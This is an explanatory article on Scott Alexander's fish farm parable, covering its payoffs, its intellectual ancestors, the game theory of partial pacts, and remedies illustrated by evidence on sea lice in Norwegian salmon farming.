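# The fish farm parable in "Meditations on Moloch"

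## The story of the lake and where it comes from

The fish farm parable is a thought experiment about a thousand fish farmers who share one lake and, each acting sensibly, ruin it. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under that pen name, wrote the parable and first used it in the Non-Libertarian FAQ, a long web document arguing with libertarians. Most readers know it from Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on why societies keep producing outcomes that nobody in them wants, where it is the third of fourteen examples and takes up less than a page. Economists had been telling versions of it, about pasture and sea fish, since 1833.

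### The story and its figures

The fullest text is in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ*. A thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company, each earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste fouls the water and lowers every farm's productivity by $1 a month, so with a thousand farms, each loses $1,000 and nobody makes any money. Then someone invents a filter that removes the waste and costs $300 a month to run. Every farm voluntarily installs one, the pollution ends, and each farm earns $700 a month.

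One farmer, Steve, gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. One farm's worth of waste now enters the lake, so Steve earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others see how much more Steve is earning and disconnect their filters too. Once four hundred filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than the $700 he earned when every filter was running, and the farmers who still run theirs earn $300. Steve calls for a voluntary agreement, the Filter Pact, and everyone signs it except Mike, who is "sort of a jerk". Mike earns $999, the signatories earn $699, and they slowly begin switching their filters off again.

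| Farms with the filter off | A farm without a filter earns | A farm with a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 (Steve, later Mike) | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

In every row, a farm starts with $1,000, loses $1 for each farm on the lake (including itself) that is not filtering, and pays $300 if its own filter is on.

That rule depends on reading the $1 as a loss to every farm, though Alexander's wording is loose enough to allow other readings. He writes that each farm pollutes enough "to lower productivity in the lake by $1/month". If this meant $1 for the lake as a whole, a thousand farms would do $1,000 of damage in total, or $1 each. Every farm would still earn $999, and nobody would have a reason to spend $300 on a filter. The farms end up with nothing only if each farm's waste costs every farm $1. Steve's case confirms this reading, since the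 other 999 farmers each drop from $700 to $699 when he alone turns off his filter. The blog Nintil, whose author leans libertarian, published a long reply to the essay that retells the story the same way, with a loss of $1,000 a month per farm.

On this reading, one unfiltered farm costs every farm in the lake a dollar a month, for a total of $1,000 in damage that $300 would prevent. A single company that owned all thousand farms would run every filter and collect $700,000 a month, while a thousand separate owners who all leave their filters off collect nothing.

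### From the FAQ to the essay

Nintil's later reply to the whole FAQ, *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, dates Alexander's original to 2010 and a revision to 2013. When Alexander quoted the story in the 2014 essay, he gave its source as version 2.0. He put the FAQ back online in 2017, by popular request and for historical interest, with a note that it "no longer completely reflects my current views", though he had not come to think anything in it was outright false. He also wrote there that the FAQ was from "about five years ago", which fits the revision better than the original.

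It is uncertain whether the lake was already in the FAQ in 2010. The best evidence is a point-by-point reply to the FAQ, under its other title, *Why I Hate Your Freedom*, by a libertarian who signs as Sarah. The reply links to a blog post from June 2012, so it is no older than that, but its question numbers don't match those of the later FAQ, so Sarah was probably answering the earlier version. Sarah summarizes each of Alexander's answers in a line. The answer on environmental regulation is summarized as an explanation of externalities and free riders, and the next as the collapse of the cod industry. Neither summary mentions a lake, but between them is an imagined objection, "This would never happen in real life", which makes little sense unless Alexander had just described something happening. In the later FAQ, the cod come directly after the lake. The older text therefore probably had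 some illustration at this point, quite possibly the lake, though a one-line summary is too brief to confirm it.

Alexander wrote the story to answer the argument that government restrictions on trade can only take good options away, because people in a free market trade only when they expect to gain and so every trade benefits both sides. He replies in Slate Star Codex that this treats the economy as a set of separate buyers and sellers, when each transaction affects everybody else. The farmers on the lake are neither coerced nor misinformed, but they still end up with $0 when $700 was available.

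Alexander is arguing only against libertarians who start from the belief that "government can do no right and private industry can do no wrong". He says he has no quarrel with those who look at policies one by one and often prefer a hands-off approach, and he disclaims any attempt to prove that governments generally do better than markets. An invented lake is enough to answer someone who claims to know from first principles that free exchange always gives the best result, because a single counterexample refutes that claim if it is coherent, even if it isn't real. Whether a government would do better on an actual lake is an empirical question, which is presumably why Alexander turns immediately to the cod.

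*Meditations on Moloch*, which appeared on 30 July 2014, uses the story differently, leaving the farmers' problem unsolved. In the FAQ, the story continues for two more paragraphs, in which Steve makes himself King of the Lake and compels everyone to filter, and Alexander explains why dividing the water into private plots would not help. The essay stops quoting just before that point. After the quotation, which Nintil reproduces, Alexander says that the more he thinks about the story, the more it feels like the core of his objection to libertarianism, and jokes that version 3.0 of the FAQ will be this one example pasted two hundred times. He then contrasts two points of view. From a "god's-eye-view", polluting the lake is plainly a bad idea. From within the system, no single farmer can keep the lake clean, and buying a filter may well be a mistake.

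He applies the same two viewpoints to almost every other example on the list, from arms races to cancer, and calls them all multipolar traps. By then he has mostly stopped discussing libertarianism, and the lake is one example of a much more general problem.

### Four terms

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that one party's action puts on others who had no say in it. When Steve switches off his filter, he saves $300 and costs his neighbours $999, or $1 each. Slate Star Codex introduces the idea with the example of a man who sells his house to an incompetent wasp farmer. Both are content with the sale, but the wasps sting the whole neighbourhood. The lake is different because every fish farmer is both polluter and victim, while the people stung do not keep wasps. The fish farmers as a group would therefore be better off if they all stopped polluting.

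Economists don't count pecuniary externalities, which affect third parties only through prices, as problems of this kind. In Nintil's example, someone who buys orange juice slightly raises the price for other drinkers, but the sellers gain what the drinkers lose. Dirty water, by contrast, reduces output, and nobody gains what is lost.

The lake is a *commons*, a resource that many people use and that no one can easily be kept from using. It is a commons more because its water moves between the farms than because of who owns it. Both clean and dirty water reach every farm, whether or not its owner paid for a filter.

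*Free riding* means enjoying what others pay for without paying one's own share. Mike is a free rider because he earns his $999 a month only if his 999 neighbours each spend $300 a month to keep the lake clean. If they all behaved as he does, he would earn nothing.

A group faces a *collective action problem* when everyone would gain if all acted, but each member does better by leaving it to others. Here, acting together gains each farm $700, and the temptation to leave it to others is the $300 running cost. Alexander calls this a "coordination problem", a term game theorists often keep for milder cases, such as choosing a side of the road to drive on, where each person is glad to do whatever the rest are doing. Mike, by contrast, prefers not to filter even though he knows everyone else is filtering.

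### The older versions

Alexander tells the story without mentioning any predecessor, but it has at least four, and each worked out a different part of it.

The earliest is William Forster Lloyd, a clergyman and economist at Oxford, who published two lectures on population in 1833. Lloyd wanted to know why the cattle on common land were "so puny and stunted", as quoted in the magazine *The Land*, and why the common itself was so bare compared with the enclosed fields beside it. He answered by comparing two graziers. One adds cattle to his own field, which is already fully stocked. He gains nothing, because the new animals eat grass that the old ones would have eaten. The other adds cattle to a common, where the loss of grass is spread across all the animals, most of which belong to other people. As Wikipedia's *Tragedy of the commons* summarizes it, the herder takes the benefit of each extra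 animal while the whole group shares the damage. Steve likewise keeps the whole $300 and bears one thousandth of the harm. Lloyd's real subject was workers raising large families for a crowded labour market, and he used the pasture as an analogy.

In 1954, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon applied the argument to fisheries in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. He asked why fishermen tended to be poor when the seas they worked were so rich. A sole owner of a fishing ground would stop sending out boats once another boat added less to the total catch than it cost to run. Where anyone may fish, nobody makes that calculation. Suppose ten boats each land $100 worth of fish a day, and an eleventh would lower the average to $95. The total catch rises from $1,000 to $1,045, so the new boat adds only $45. Its skipper still lands $95 worth of fish, so he will go out if a day's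 fishing costs $60. Others follow until the average catch barely covers costs and the surplus the fishery could have yielded is gone.

Gordon's result resembles the part of the lake story in which a thousand businesses on a productive lake make no money, but the causes differ. In Gordon's account, the surplus tends towards zero whatever the figures, because newcomers keep arriving. Alexander's lake has a fixed thousand farms, and their profit is exactly zero because he chose figures that cancel out.

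The American economist Mancur Olson supplied the point about numbers. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that large groups of rational, self-interested people generally will not act together to further a shared interest unless someone compels them or offers each member a separate reward for taking part. Social scientists had commonly assumed that groups act on shared interests much as individuals act on personal ones. Olson reasoned that a member who contributes bears the full burden of the contribution but receives only a share of the benefit, and that this share shrinks as the group grows. One of his examples was an industry of many competing firms, which would all like a higher price but will not cut their own output to raise it.

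The lake's figures make the effect of size easy to see. Keep the damage from one farm's waste at $1,000 a month, and let the farms on the lake divide it equally. If there are three farms, each bears $333 of the harm from its own waste, more than the $300 a filter costs, so each will filter without any agreement at all. With four farms the share falls to $250 and the filters go off. With a thousand it is $1. (This treats the damage as a fixed sum to be split. If each farm's waste cost every other farm $1 however many there were, the number of farms would make no difference to what any one of them gained by filtering.)

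The closest and most recent ancestor of the lake story is Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which took up Lloyd's pasture and gave the problem the name it still has. Hardin, an ecologist, imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman gets the proceeds and everyone bears the overgrazing, so the sensible choice is to add it, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and each is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without limit". Like Lloyd, Hardin was writing mainly about population. He also applied the idea to crowded national parks, which he thought could be sold off or have entry rationed by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He called all of these options objectionable but insisted that people would have to choose one.

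Hardin then turned to pollution, where the tragedy reappears "in a reverse way" because the polluter puts something into the commons, such as sewage, chemicals or fumes, instead of taking something out as the herdsman does. A rational polluter finds that his share of the cost of the waste he discharges is less than the cost of purifying it first, and since this holds for everyone, everyone discharges. Alexander's lake is the same case, with the share set at $1 and the purifying at $300. Hardin also saw the difficulty with private plots. Air and water, unlike a pasture, cannot easily be fenced, so he looked to coercive laws, or to taxes that would make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it.

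Alexander's farmers understand their problem. They have seen the lake clean and earned $700 a month from it, and they draw up an agreement to get back there, but the agreement fails. Hardin's polluters and Lloyd's graziers, by contrast, never hold a meeting. They keep making the same private calculation until the resource is spent, so a reader could suppose that the trouble would end if somebody explained it to them.

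## Why each farmer switches off the filter, and why the pact fails

Understanding the problem does not help the farmers, because it does not change what each farmer earns with the filter on or off. If *u* farms have their filters off, an unfiltered farm earns 1000 − *u* dollars a month and a filtered one earns 700 − *u*.

### What one switch does

If a farmer runs his filter while *u* others do not, he earns 700 − *u* dollars. If he switches it off, he earns 999 − *u* dollars. He gains $299 because he saves the $300 filter cost but loses $1 to his own waste. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so all the farms together lose a net $700.

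None of these amounts depends on *u*. A farmer whose neighbours all filter goes from $700 to $999 by switching off, and the last farmer still filtering goes from a loss of $299 to zero. Switching off is a *dominant choice*, meaning that it earns a farmer more whatever the others do.

The thousand farms make a total profit of 700 × (1000 − *u*), or $700 for every filter still running.

Defectors earn more than they would if everyone filtered until 300 filters are off, when a farm without a filter earns the same $700. Past that point even the defectors are worse off than if all had filtered, and once 700 filters are off, the remaining filter users earn nothing. Yet no farmer has a reason to switch back on. With 400 filters off, including Steve's, he earns $600, but he would earn $301 if he turned his filter on again.

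### Schelling's definition and the number 301

The farmers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the two-player game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. With more than two players the definition is ambiguous, because "the other player" could mean one neighbour, all of them or any number in between. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1973), extends the game to any number of people. It begins with a hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but went without one because the others did, and who would not have minded a rule requiring helmets.

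Schelling's *multi-person prisoner's dilemma* has four conditions. The first is that everyone faces the same either-or choice with the same payoffs, as the thousand identical farms do. The second is that everyone has the same dominant choice, which on the lake is to switch off the filter. The third is that each person, whichever way he chooses, is better off when more of the others choose against their dominant choice. The lake meets this condition because each extra filter adds $1 to every other farm's profit.

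The fourth condition is that there is some number *k*, greater than one, such that *k* people who cooperate while everyone else defects are better off than if nobody cooperated, while any smaller group is not. Schelling calls *k* the minimum size of a viable coalition. Suppose *c* farms on the lake filter. The other 1000 − *c* do not, so each filter user earns 700 − (1000 − *c*), or *c* − 300. Farms earn nothing when nobody filters, so 300 filter users would be no better off, and *k* is 301.

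This number depends on the price of a filter and the damage that one farm does to another, not on how many farms share the lake. Schelling's example of such a case is a group of whalers who want a lighthouse. If enough of them share the cost, they come out ahead however many others use the light for free. He contrasts this with limits on the whaling itself, where enough unrestrained whalers can make restraint pointless for any number of others. The lake is like the lighthouse because an extra polluter costs a farmer the same amount whether the farmer's own filter is on or off.

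The lake is a simple case in two other ways. The gain from defecting stays at $299 however many farms filter, whereas in some of Schelling's cases it grows as more people cooperate and in others it shrinks. The lake also does best when everybody filters, and no farmer can claim that his waste is harmless because the others are filtering. With vaccination, the best outcome may leave some people out, because the protection levels off before everyone has had the injection, and people must then decide who goes without it.

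### Deciding whether to sign

Alexander's Filter Pact fails in two ways. Mike refuses to sign, and then the farmers who did sign switch off their filters. The second failure is easier to explain, because a pact that nobody enforces doesn't change the payoffs, and a farmer still gains $299 by switching off. An optimist might therefore blame only weak enforcement. A well-known argument in economics, the Coase theorem, named after Ronald Coase, supports this view. According to the theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that leaves no possible gain unclaimed.

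In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997, published in a journal in 2000), Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson assume that enforcement is free and still find a problem. (Olson also wrote *The Logic of Collective Action*.) They argue that if an agreement is to be voluntary, people must also be free to stay out of the bargaining. They therefore split the process into two stages, in which each person first decides separately whether to take part, and those who join then bargain among themselves. In their simple model, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small costs of making a deal eliminate the efficient outcome.

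To apply this to the lake, assume that the farms that join will do whatever is best for them as a group, and that each is bound by the group's decision. If 300 or fewer join, they gain nothing by filtering and leave their filters off. If 301 join, they filter, and each earns $1 while each outsider earns $301. The pact of 301 holds because no farmer gains by leaving or joining. If a member left, the remaining 300 would stop filtering, and his profit would fall from $1 to nothing. If an outsider joined, his profit would fall from $301 to $2.

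A pact of 302 does not hold, because a member can leave and the other 301 will carry on without him. The same is true of every larger pact.

| Farms in the pact | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Whole lake earns | A member who leaves then earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | $1 | $301 | $210,700 | $0 (the pact ends) |
| 302 | $2 | $302 | $211,400 | $301 |
| 650 | $350 | $650 | $455,000 | $649 |
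| 1,000 | $700 | – | $700,000 | $999 |

The last row shows Mike's position. The other 999 farmers could announce that they will all switch off unless he signs, and if he believed them he would sign, since $700 is better than nothing. But once he has refused, they would each earn $699 by filtering anyway and nothing by carrying out the threat. Mike can work this out too, so he has no reason to believe the threat. The members of a pact of 301 don't need a threat, because if one of them left, the rest would earn no more by filtering than by switching off.

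The lake can also end up with no pact at all. A farmer who joins alone changes nothing, so he has no reason to join, and the same is true for any number of members up to 299. Alexander is suitably cautious in Slate Star Codex when he concludes that the incentive to let others sign "can lead to" an equilibrium in which nobody does. He leaves out the partial pact, which recovers 30 per cent of what the lake could earn.

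Several partial pacts could do better still. Schelling asked whether the people outside one coalition might find it worthwhile to form another, and on the lake they would. If 301 of the 699 outsiders form a second pact, each member's income rises from $301 to $302, and a third group of 301 can then do the same. Then 903 farms would be running filters, and the remaining 97 would be too few for a fourth pact. Schelling also noticed that a first coalition can be too large for this to work. A first pact of 700 would leave only 300 farms outside, and they would gain nothing by forming their own.

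### Who would the members be?

Identical farmers have no obvious way to decide which 301 of them will settle for $1 while their neighbours collect $301. Fuhai Hong and Larry Karp studied this difficulty in a model of environmental treaties whose structure is the same as the lake's. In Hong and Karp (2012), *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, each country's effort to cut pollution brings every country a benefit of 1 and costs the country that makes it more than 1. With a thousand countries and a cost of 300, this is Alexander's lake. (Hong and Karp assume that a group which would only break even goes ahead, so their pact would have 300 members instead of 301.)

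They suppose that each country joins with some probability, the same for all, rather than definitely joining or staying out. On the lake, a farmer gains $1 by joining if exactly 300 others have joined, because his membership brings the pact into force. If more than 300 have joined, he loses $299. The expected gain and loss balance only when each farmer joins with a probability of about one in 700. On average, one or two farmers would then join, and the chance of getting 301 is negligible. The partial pact is thus stable once it exists, but farmers who cannot agree beforehand on who should join are very unlikely to form it.

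Hong and Karp also point out that a lower cost can make a pact achieve less in the usual version of the model, where each country makes a definite choice. Suppose a better filter costs $30 a month instead of $300. A pact now needs only 31 farms to be worthwhile, so it holds at that size. The farms on the lake together earn $30,070, far less than the $210,700 they earned with the expensive filter, even though full cooperation would now be worth $970,000. A cheaper filter lets more farmers stay out without bringing down the pact, because fewer farms are needed to make it worthwhile. When countries join at random, a lower cost can have the opposite effect. Hong and Karp find that if the cost is low enough, most countries join and the free-riding problem nearly disappears. On the lake, that would take a filter priced barely above the $1 of damage that a farm does to itself.

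Not everyone accepts Dixit and Olson's case against the Coase theorem. A defender can object that the theorem assumes well-defined property rights, and that nobody has such rights over a benefit that no one can be excluded from (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011, *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*). A defender can also ask why people who see an efficient equilibrium would fail to coordinate on it. Ellingsen and Paltseva answer with examples in which owners can exclude others and every equilibrium is still inefficient. Their later article, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, finds that two parties always reach an efficient contract in their model. With more than two, voluntary participation can lead to too little of a shared good being provided, because some people stay out of the deal to benefit from what the others agree to.

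They also point out that their result depends largely on the assumption that someone who stays out cannot later make or accept an offer during the bargaining. This matters on the lake because one more filter would be worth $301 to the 301 members together and would cost its owner $299, so the members could profitably pay an outsider to run one. If outsiders could accept such offers, the pact could grow. But a farmer who expected to be paid later for filtering would have even less reason to sign up at the start.

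### Treaties between countries

Most of the work on partial pacts concerns countries, which have no government above them to enforce an agreement. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examined which treaties would survive when any country may leave. In one of his examples, which the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) worked through in a study of such treaties, ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. Together they earn 38,000 without a treaty and would earn 200,000 with full cooperation.

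The stable treaty has three members. Each earns 4,600, while each of the seven outsiders earns 6,200. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining, so it prefers to stay out. The total is 57,200, which means the treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

Unlike the farmers, Barrett's countries can choose how much to cut pollution. Each of the three members cuts it by 120 units, but if one left, the other two would each cut only 80. Leaving therefore brings a modest penalty. In the lake's pact of 301 farmers, the penalty is all-or-nothing, because one departure stops every filter.

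In both cases the pact stays small for the reason Kolstad (2011) gives in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences*. Members stay because the pact would collapse if one of them left, so it can be no larger than the smallest group for which cooperation is worthwhile. Barrett's simulations, as Kolstad summarizes them, produce some treaties with many members, but generally when cooperation has little to add. Few countries join when it would add a great deal.

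### How people play the game

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. Each player first decided separately whether to take part. Those who joined then bargained over how much to provide of a good that would benefit every player, including those who had stayed out. The groups fell short of full efficiency, as Dixit and Olson had predicted, but by less than the theory implied, and the gap between prediction and behaviour was wider with more players. Hong and Lim also let players talk before they chose, and found little evidence that this helped them form the efficient group. Steve's tour of the lake to urge everyone to sign might therefore achieve less than he hoped.

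A more recent experiment also found people departing from the theory. Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2025), in *Voluntary Partnerships for Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, let players join a partnership that split its members' costs equally. Partnerships did not always form, and those that did were not always the best size. Partners often gave less than the maximum, while outsiders often gave more than the minimum that the theory predicted for them.

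Such results fit a long record of experiments, reviewed by Kolstad, in which people contribute more to a shared good than self-interest would suggest. People also cooperate more when the reward for mutual cooperation is higher. In one set of two-person prisoner's dilemmas, raising that reward from 4 to 6 increased the share of players who cooperated from 15 to 70 per cent, although the reward for defecting against a cooperator stayed at 7.

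Farmers on the lake may well be less generous, however. The share of each dollar that comes back to the contributor matters most in these experiments, and people free-ride more when that share is low. A farmer who spends $300 on filtering gets back $1, or a third of a cent per dollar.

### Two weak steps in the story

The first weak step comes before Steve does anything, when Alexander writes that all the farms "voluntarily install" the filter. With the lake fully polluted, the first farmer to run one would go from earning nothing to losing $299 a month, and every later farmer would also be worse off for installing one. Alexander says a few paragraphs later that a self-interested person never has any incentive to use a filter. If the farmers installed theirs under some earlier agreement, that agreement worked, and he would need to explain why the Filter Pact cannot.

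He could repair the step by making the farmers less selfish. Many of the laboratory subjects in Kolstad's review are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do. Such farmers might well install a thousand filters and then abandon them when Steve got away with switching his off. Free riding also tends to increase when people play the same game repeatedly, which is roughly what happens on the lake. But these farmers do not have a fully dominant choice, because they care about more than their monthly profit, and a pact might do better among them than the payoff table suggests.

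The collapse is the other weak step. The farmers disconnect their filters after they see how much Steve is making, but a farmer who only wanted to maximize profit would not have waited for Steve, since switching off was worth $299 from the first day. These farmers are copying a successful neighbour, so they need to know what he earns and why, which is easy in a story and harder on a real lake. Schelling includes fouling a public pond among his examples of choices that other people may be unable to see. If Steve's filter were out of sight and his accounts private, his neighbours would notice only that their profits had fallen from $700 to $699.

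Imitation also weakens the case for switching off, because the $299 gain assumes that the other farms carry on as before. If Steve expects them to copy him, he has to weigh a short period of earning $999 against profits that fall below $700 once more than 300 filters are off, and eventually to nothing. Hong and Karp note that some economists who study treaties model countries as "farsighted" in this way, with each considering how its own departure would affect the others' decisions. A farmer who expected to be copied might leave his filter on, but none of Alexander's farmers expects this, even though they watch one another's profits closely enough to copy Steve.

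## Ways to keep the filters running, and what real fish farms show

A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 a month. Any remedy therefore has to penalise him by more than that or make him bear more of the damage he causes. Alexander proposed force, while his critics have proposed contracts, private ownership and the pressure of dealing with the same neighbours every month.

### The King of the Lake

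In Slate Star Codex, Steve's solution is to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who doesn't filter. If he catches every offender, a fine of $300 is enough. If he inspects only one farm in ten each month, the fine has to exceed $2,990, because a farmer who stops filtering is sure to gain $299 and has only a one-in-ten chance of being fined. A farm that earns at most $999 a month may not have that much. If Steve can take no more than a month's profit, he has to inspect about 300 farms a month. At $100 an inspection, that would cost each farm $30 and leave it with $670 a month, compared with nothing if no one filtered.

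He could also charge for waste instead of forbidding it. Any monthly charge above $299 would keep Alexander's identical farms filtering. A charge of $999, the harm one farm does to the others, would also work well if filter costs differed between farms. A farm whose filter cost $1,500 a month would pay the charge and keep polluting. The farmers together would be better off than if it filtered, because the filter would cost more than the $1,000 of damage it prevented.

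Alexander doesn't explain what would keep Steve honest. The farmers earn nothing on a fully polluted lake, so the king could take $699 a month from each of them and still leave them a dollar better off than without him. This is consistent with Alexander's claim that force can produce a larger total than free choice, but it doesn't settle how much of that total the farmers would keep.

### A contract that binds only if everyone signs

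Nintil argues that the farmers can manage without a king. They sign a contract in court in which each promises to run a filter, and which binds nobody until all thousand have signed, much as a Kickstarter project takes no money unless it reaches its target. The court then fines anyone who turns off his filter until he turns it back on. Signing gains a farmer $700 if the other 999 have signed, and costs him nothing if someone else has refused.

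A court's fine keeps the filters running just as the king's does. Nintil anticipates this objection and replies that a libertarian country would have courts too. Alexander had already argued, about the wasp farmer's neighbours, that an association which everyone must join, and which collects dues and punishes rule-breakers, is just a government by another name. The disagreement is largely about what to call the body that collects the fine. But Nintil's farmers, unlike Steve's subjects, agree to the fines beforehand, so the contract can't bind Mike if he refuses to sign, while the king can fine him anyway.

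The condition that everyone must sign puts little pressure on Mike, because the other 999 could sign a second contract without him. They could instead pay him to run his filter. It would save each of them $1 and cost him a net $299, so about 30 cents from each is enough. Mike would end up with $999.70 and the others with $699.70, which is 70 cents more than if they had left him out. Nintil points out that such payments change who gets the money but leave the lake's total at $700,000.

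Paying Mike to filter rewards refusal. If a hundred farmers held out, each of the other 900 would have to pay about $33 and keep $667, while every holdout would end up with $999. The payers would still come out ahead with as many as 700 holdouts, so a great many farmers could try to hold out for payment. Nintil proposes that the court first decide whether anyone has a right to pollute. If the lake is common property, the rest can impose rules on Mike and owe him nothing. But then he must filter even if he hasn't signed, so the remedy is no longer purely a contract.

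### Fewer owners

Some readers have objected that economists would use the same story to argue for privatization. Alexander expected this and says in Slate Star Codex that he chose fish farming because privatization fails there. If the lake were sold in parcels, waste would still drift between them. An owner could perhaps sue whoever fouled his water, but Steve's waste costs each neighbour only $1 a month, and hardly anyone would go to court over that. The neighbours would have to sue together, and each would prefer to let the others pay the lawyer.

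Putting many farms under one owner works better. Each filter a company runs saves it $1 on every farm it owns, so filtering pays once it owns more than 300 farms. A single owner of the lake would run every filter, and three equal owners would too, but four would not, just as when three or four farms split the damage between them.

A company that owned only 301 farms would filter even if the other 699 farmers never did. The result would be the same as with the smallest stable pact, except that none of the 301 farms could leave. Such a company would be hard to assemble, because a farmer who expects the merger to go ahead without him expects to earn $301 a month by staying independent, and will want a price that reflects those earnings. A company that acquired every farm might also use its position to charge more for fish.

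Private rights work better for wild fish than for drifting waste, because a regulator can fix the total catch and divide it into shares for fishermen to own. Nintil's FAQ calls fishing quotas an approximation to property rights. The two FAQs disagree about why the Northern cod fishery off Canada collapsed. In Alexander's account, the fishermen knew the stock was in danger, but none would fish less while competitors could catch what they left, and resistance to regulation kept the government from setting strict quotas. Nintil's FAQ calls the collapse a government failure, since the state was already managing the fishery and never allowed anyone to own it.

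Both could be right, since a government may have been in charge of the cod and still failed to limit the catch strictly enough. If so, the collapse is evidence against relying on voluntary restraint and against assuming that a regulator will do its job. It is not evidence of how private owners would have done. Alexander remarks that cod fishermen never proposed a privatization scheme themselves, but according to Nintil they had no opportunity to carry one out.

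### Dealing with the same neighbours every month

Nintil's earlier reply to *Meditations on Moloch* argues that one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare. People mostly meet again, and cooperation can be the sensible choice in repeated games. Suppose the farmers agree that if anyone ever switches off a filter, they will all switch theirs off for good. Steve then chooses between $999 once and $700 every month. He keeps filtering as long as a dollar next month is worth more than about 30 cents to him today, which is true of almost any business that expects to survive the month.

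The threat is believable, too, because once everyone else has stopped filtering, no farmer gains by continuing. But it punishes accidents as severely as cheating. If each of the thousand filters has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in a given month, the chance that at least one breaks that month is about 63 per cent, and the agreement would probably end within two months.

A gentler rule would have everyone switch off their filters for one month and then start again. It deters Steve if he values a dollar next month at more than about 43 cents today, although each use costs the farmers $700,000 in total. Either rule also needs the farmers to notice an idle filter, and they could hardly do that from a one-dollar drop in profit.

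The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources for a long time, and found that many did so without a king or private plots. *Shared waters—shared problems*, a study of cooperation among Norwegian salmon farmers, draws on the conditions for cooperation she set out in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Everyone should know who belongs to the group and be able to see what the others do. Penalties should rise with the offence. The benefits should be clear, reasonably shared and not too uncertain. Ostrom also warned that cooperation imposed from above rarely works well.

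Graded penalties would fix the worst fault of the all-or-nothing threat, since a farmer with a broken filter might get a warning while his neighbours kept theirs running. But someone still has to watch for violations, and a farmer who catches Steve and gets his filter turned back on gains only $1 a month, so everyone would rather leave the watching to somebody else. Ostrom's approach is hard to apply to a thousand competing companies, and Alexander gives them no common history or customs to build on.

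All 37 fish farmers in the Norwegian study's main survey, a little over a third of the country's salmon and trout farmers, cooperated with their neighbours on daily operations and emergencies. Twenty-three said they cooperated well, and 21 wanted cooperation to be voluntary. When a toxic algal bloom killed eight million salmon on 14 farms in 2019, the farmers shared boats, pumps and staff.

That is encouraging, although the farmers were describing their own conduct, and sharing pumps in a disaster differs from paying every month for a neighbour's benefit. One admitted that "it is easier to agree on a plan, but harder when something happens." Some also said they cooperated partly because the authorities might otherwise order them to. The study concludes that this "shadow of the state" is an important condition for voluntary arrangements to succeed, so an authority like the king still plays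 a part.

### Sea lice and the number of owners

Salmon farming is a fairly direct test of whether fewer owners means cleaner water. Sea lice are parasites that slow the growth of farmed salmon, and their larvae drift for tens of kilometres between open net pens. A farm that treats its fish pays the whole cost, while its neighbours get part of the benefit. But the farm also gets much of the benefit itself, unlike Alexander's farmers, who get back $1 for every $300 they spend. Norwegian farms therefore have some reason to treat their fish even when nobody else does.

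In *Firm size and environmental effort under spatial externalities*, Lavoie and Nøstbakken (2025) followed about a thousand Norwegian farms weekly from 2012 to 2021. A typical farm had about 34 working farms within 50 kilometres, belonging to eight firms. Lavoie and Nøstbakken tested whether a farm was more likely to treat its fish when its owner held a larger share of all the salmon nearby, after allowing for the number of lice, water temperature and lasting differences between farms.

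When the owner's share rose by five percentage points, the chance of treatment in a given week rose by 0.4 percentage points, against an average of about 13 per cent. For a cluster of nine farms, that comes to one or two extra treatments a year. The effect appeared at distances of 25 to 75 kilometres and disappeared at 100, which fits how far the larvae usually drift and makes a coincidence less likely.

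This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the effect is modest. It is weaker evidence about mergers, since the shares changed mostly because fish grew and farms harvested or restocked, and only occasionally because one firm bought another. Lavoie and Nøstbakken also acknowledge that firms may have shifted their fish in response to local conditions that the data don't capture.

Other research supports this. *Prosocial Management of a Parasite in a Food Production Network* (Oglend, Asche and colleagues, 2025) compared Norwegian sites that shared an owner with sites that didn't. Sites that shared an owner coordinated their treatments more closely and had less clustering of lice. Independently owned sites tended to have more lice when they were closer together, but sites that shared an owner did not.

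In *Invasion Externalities and Firm Heterogeneity* (2023), Ceballos-Concha, Asche and Ropicki found more lice in regions of Chile and Norway where more firms held salmon. They add that development policies that support small farmers may make the parasites worse by increasing the number of owners. A 2025 journal article by Ceballos-Concha and others covers only Norway. Lavoie and Nøstbakken object that this article measures ownership over large areas and counts lice instead of treatments, which makes it hard to tell what individual firms did.

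The law requires these Norwegian farms to count their lice every week and to treat their fish when the count exceeds a limit, generally 0.5 adult female lice per fish and 0.2 during the spring migration of young wild salmon. Since 2017 Norway has also had a "traffic light" system, which divides the coast into 13 areas. *Norwegian aquaculture management and non-point source pollution* (Bakke, Pham and Armstrong, 2025) explains that the government raises or lowers the amount of fish that farms in each area may hold, depending on how many young wild salmon die there.

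This way, the regulator doesn't have to trace each louse to its source. But every licence in an area gets the same adjustment, so a farm with few lice has to cut back along with its careless neighbours. As on the lake, the careful farm pays for its own treatment and shares the reward with the other farms. The lice limits on individual farms are closer to the king's fine.

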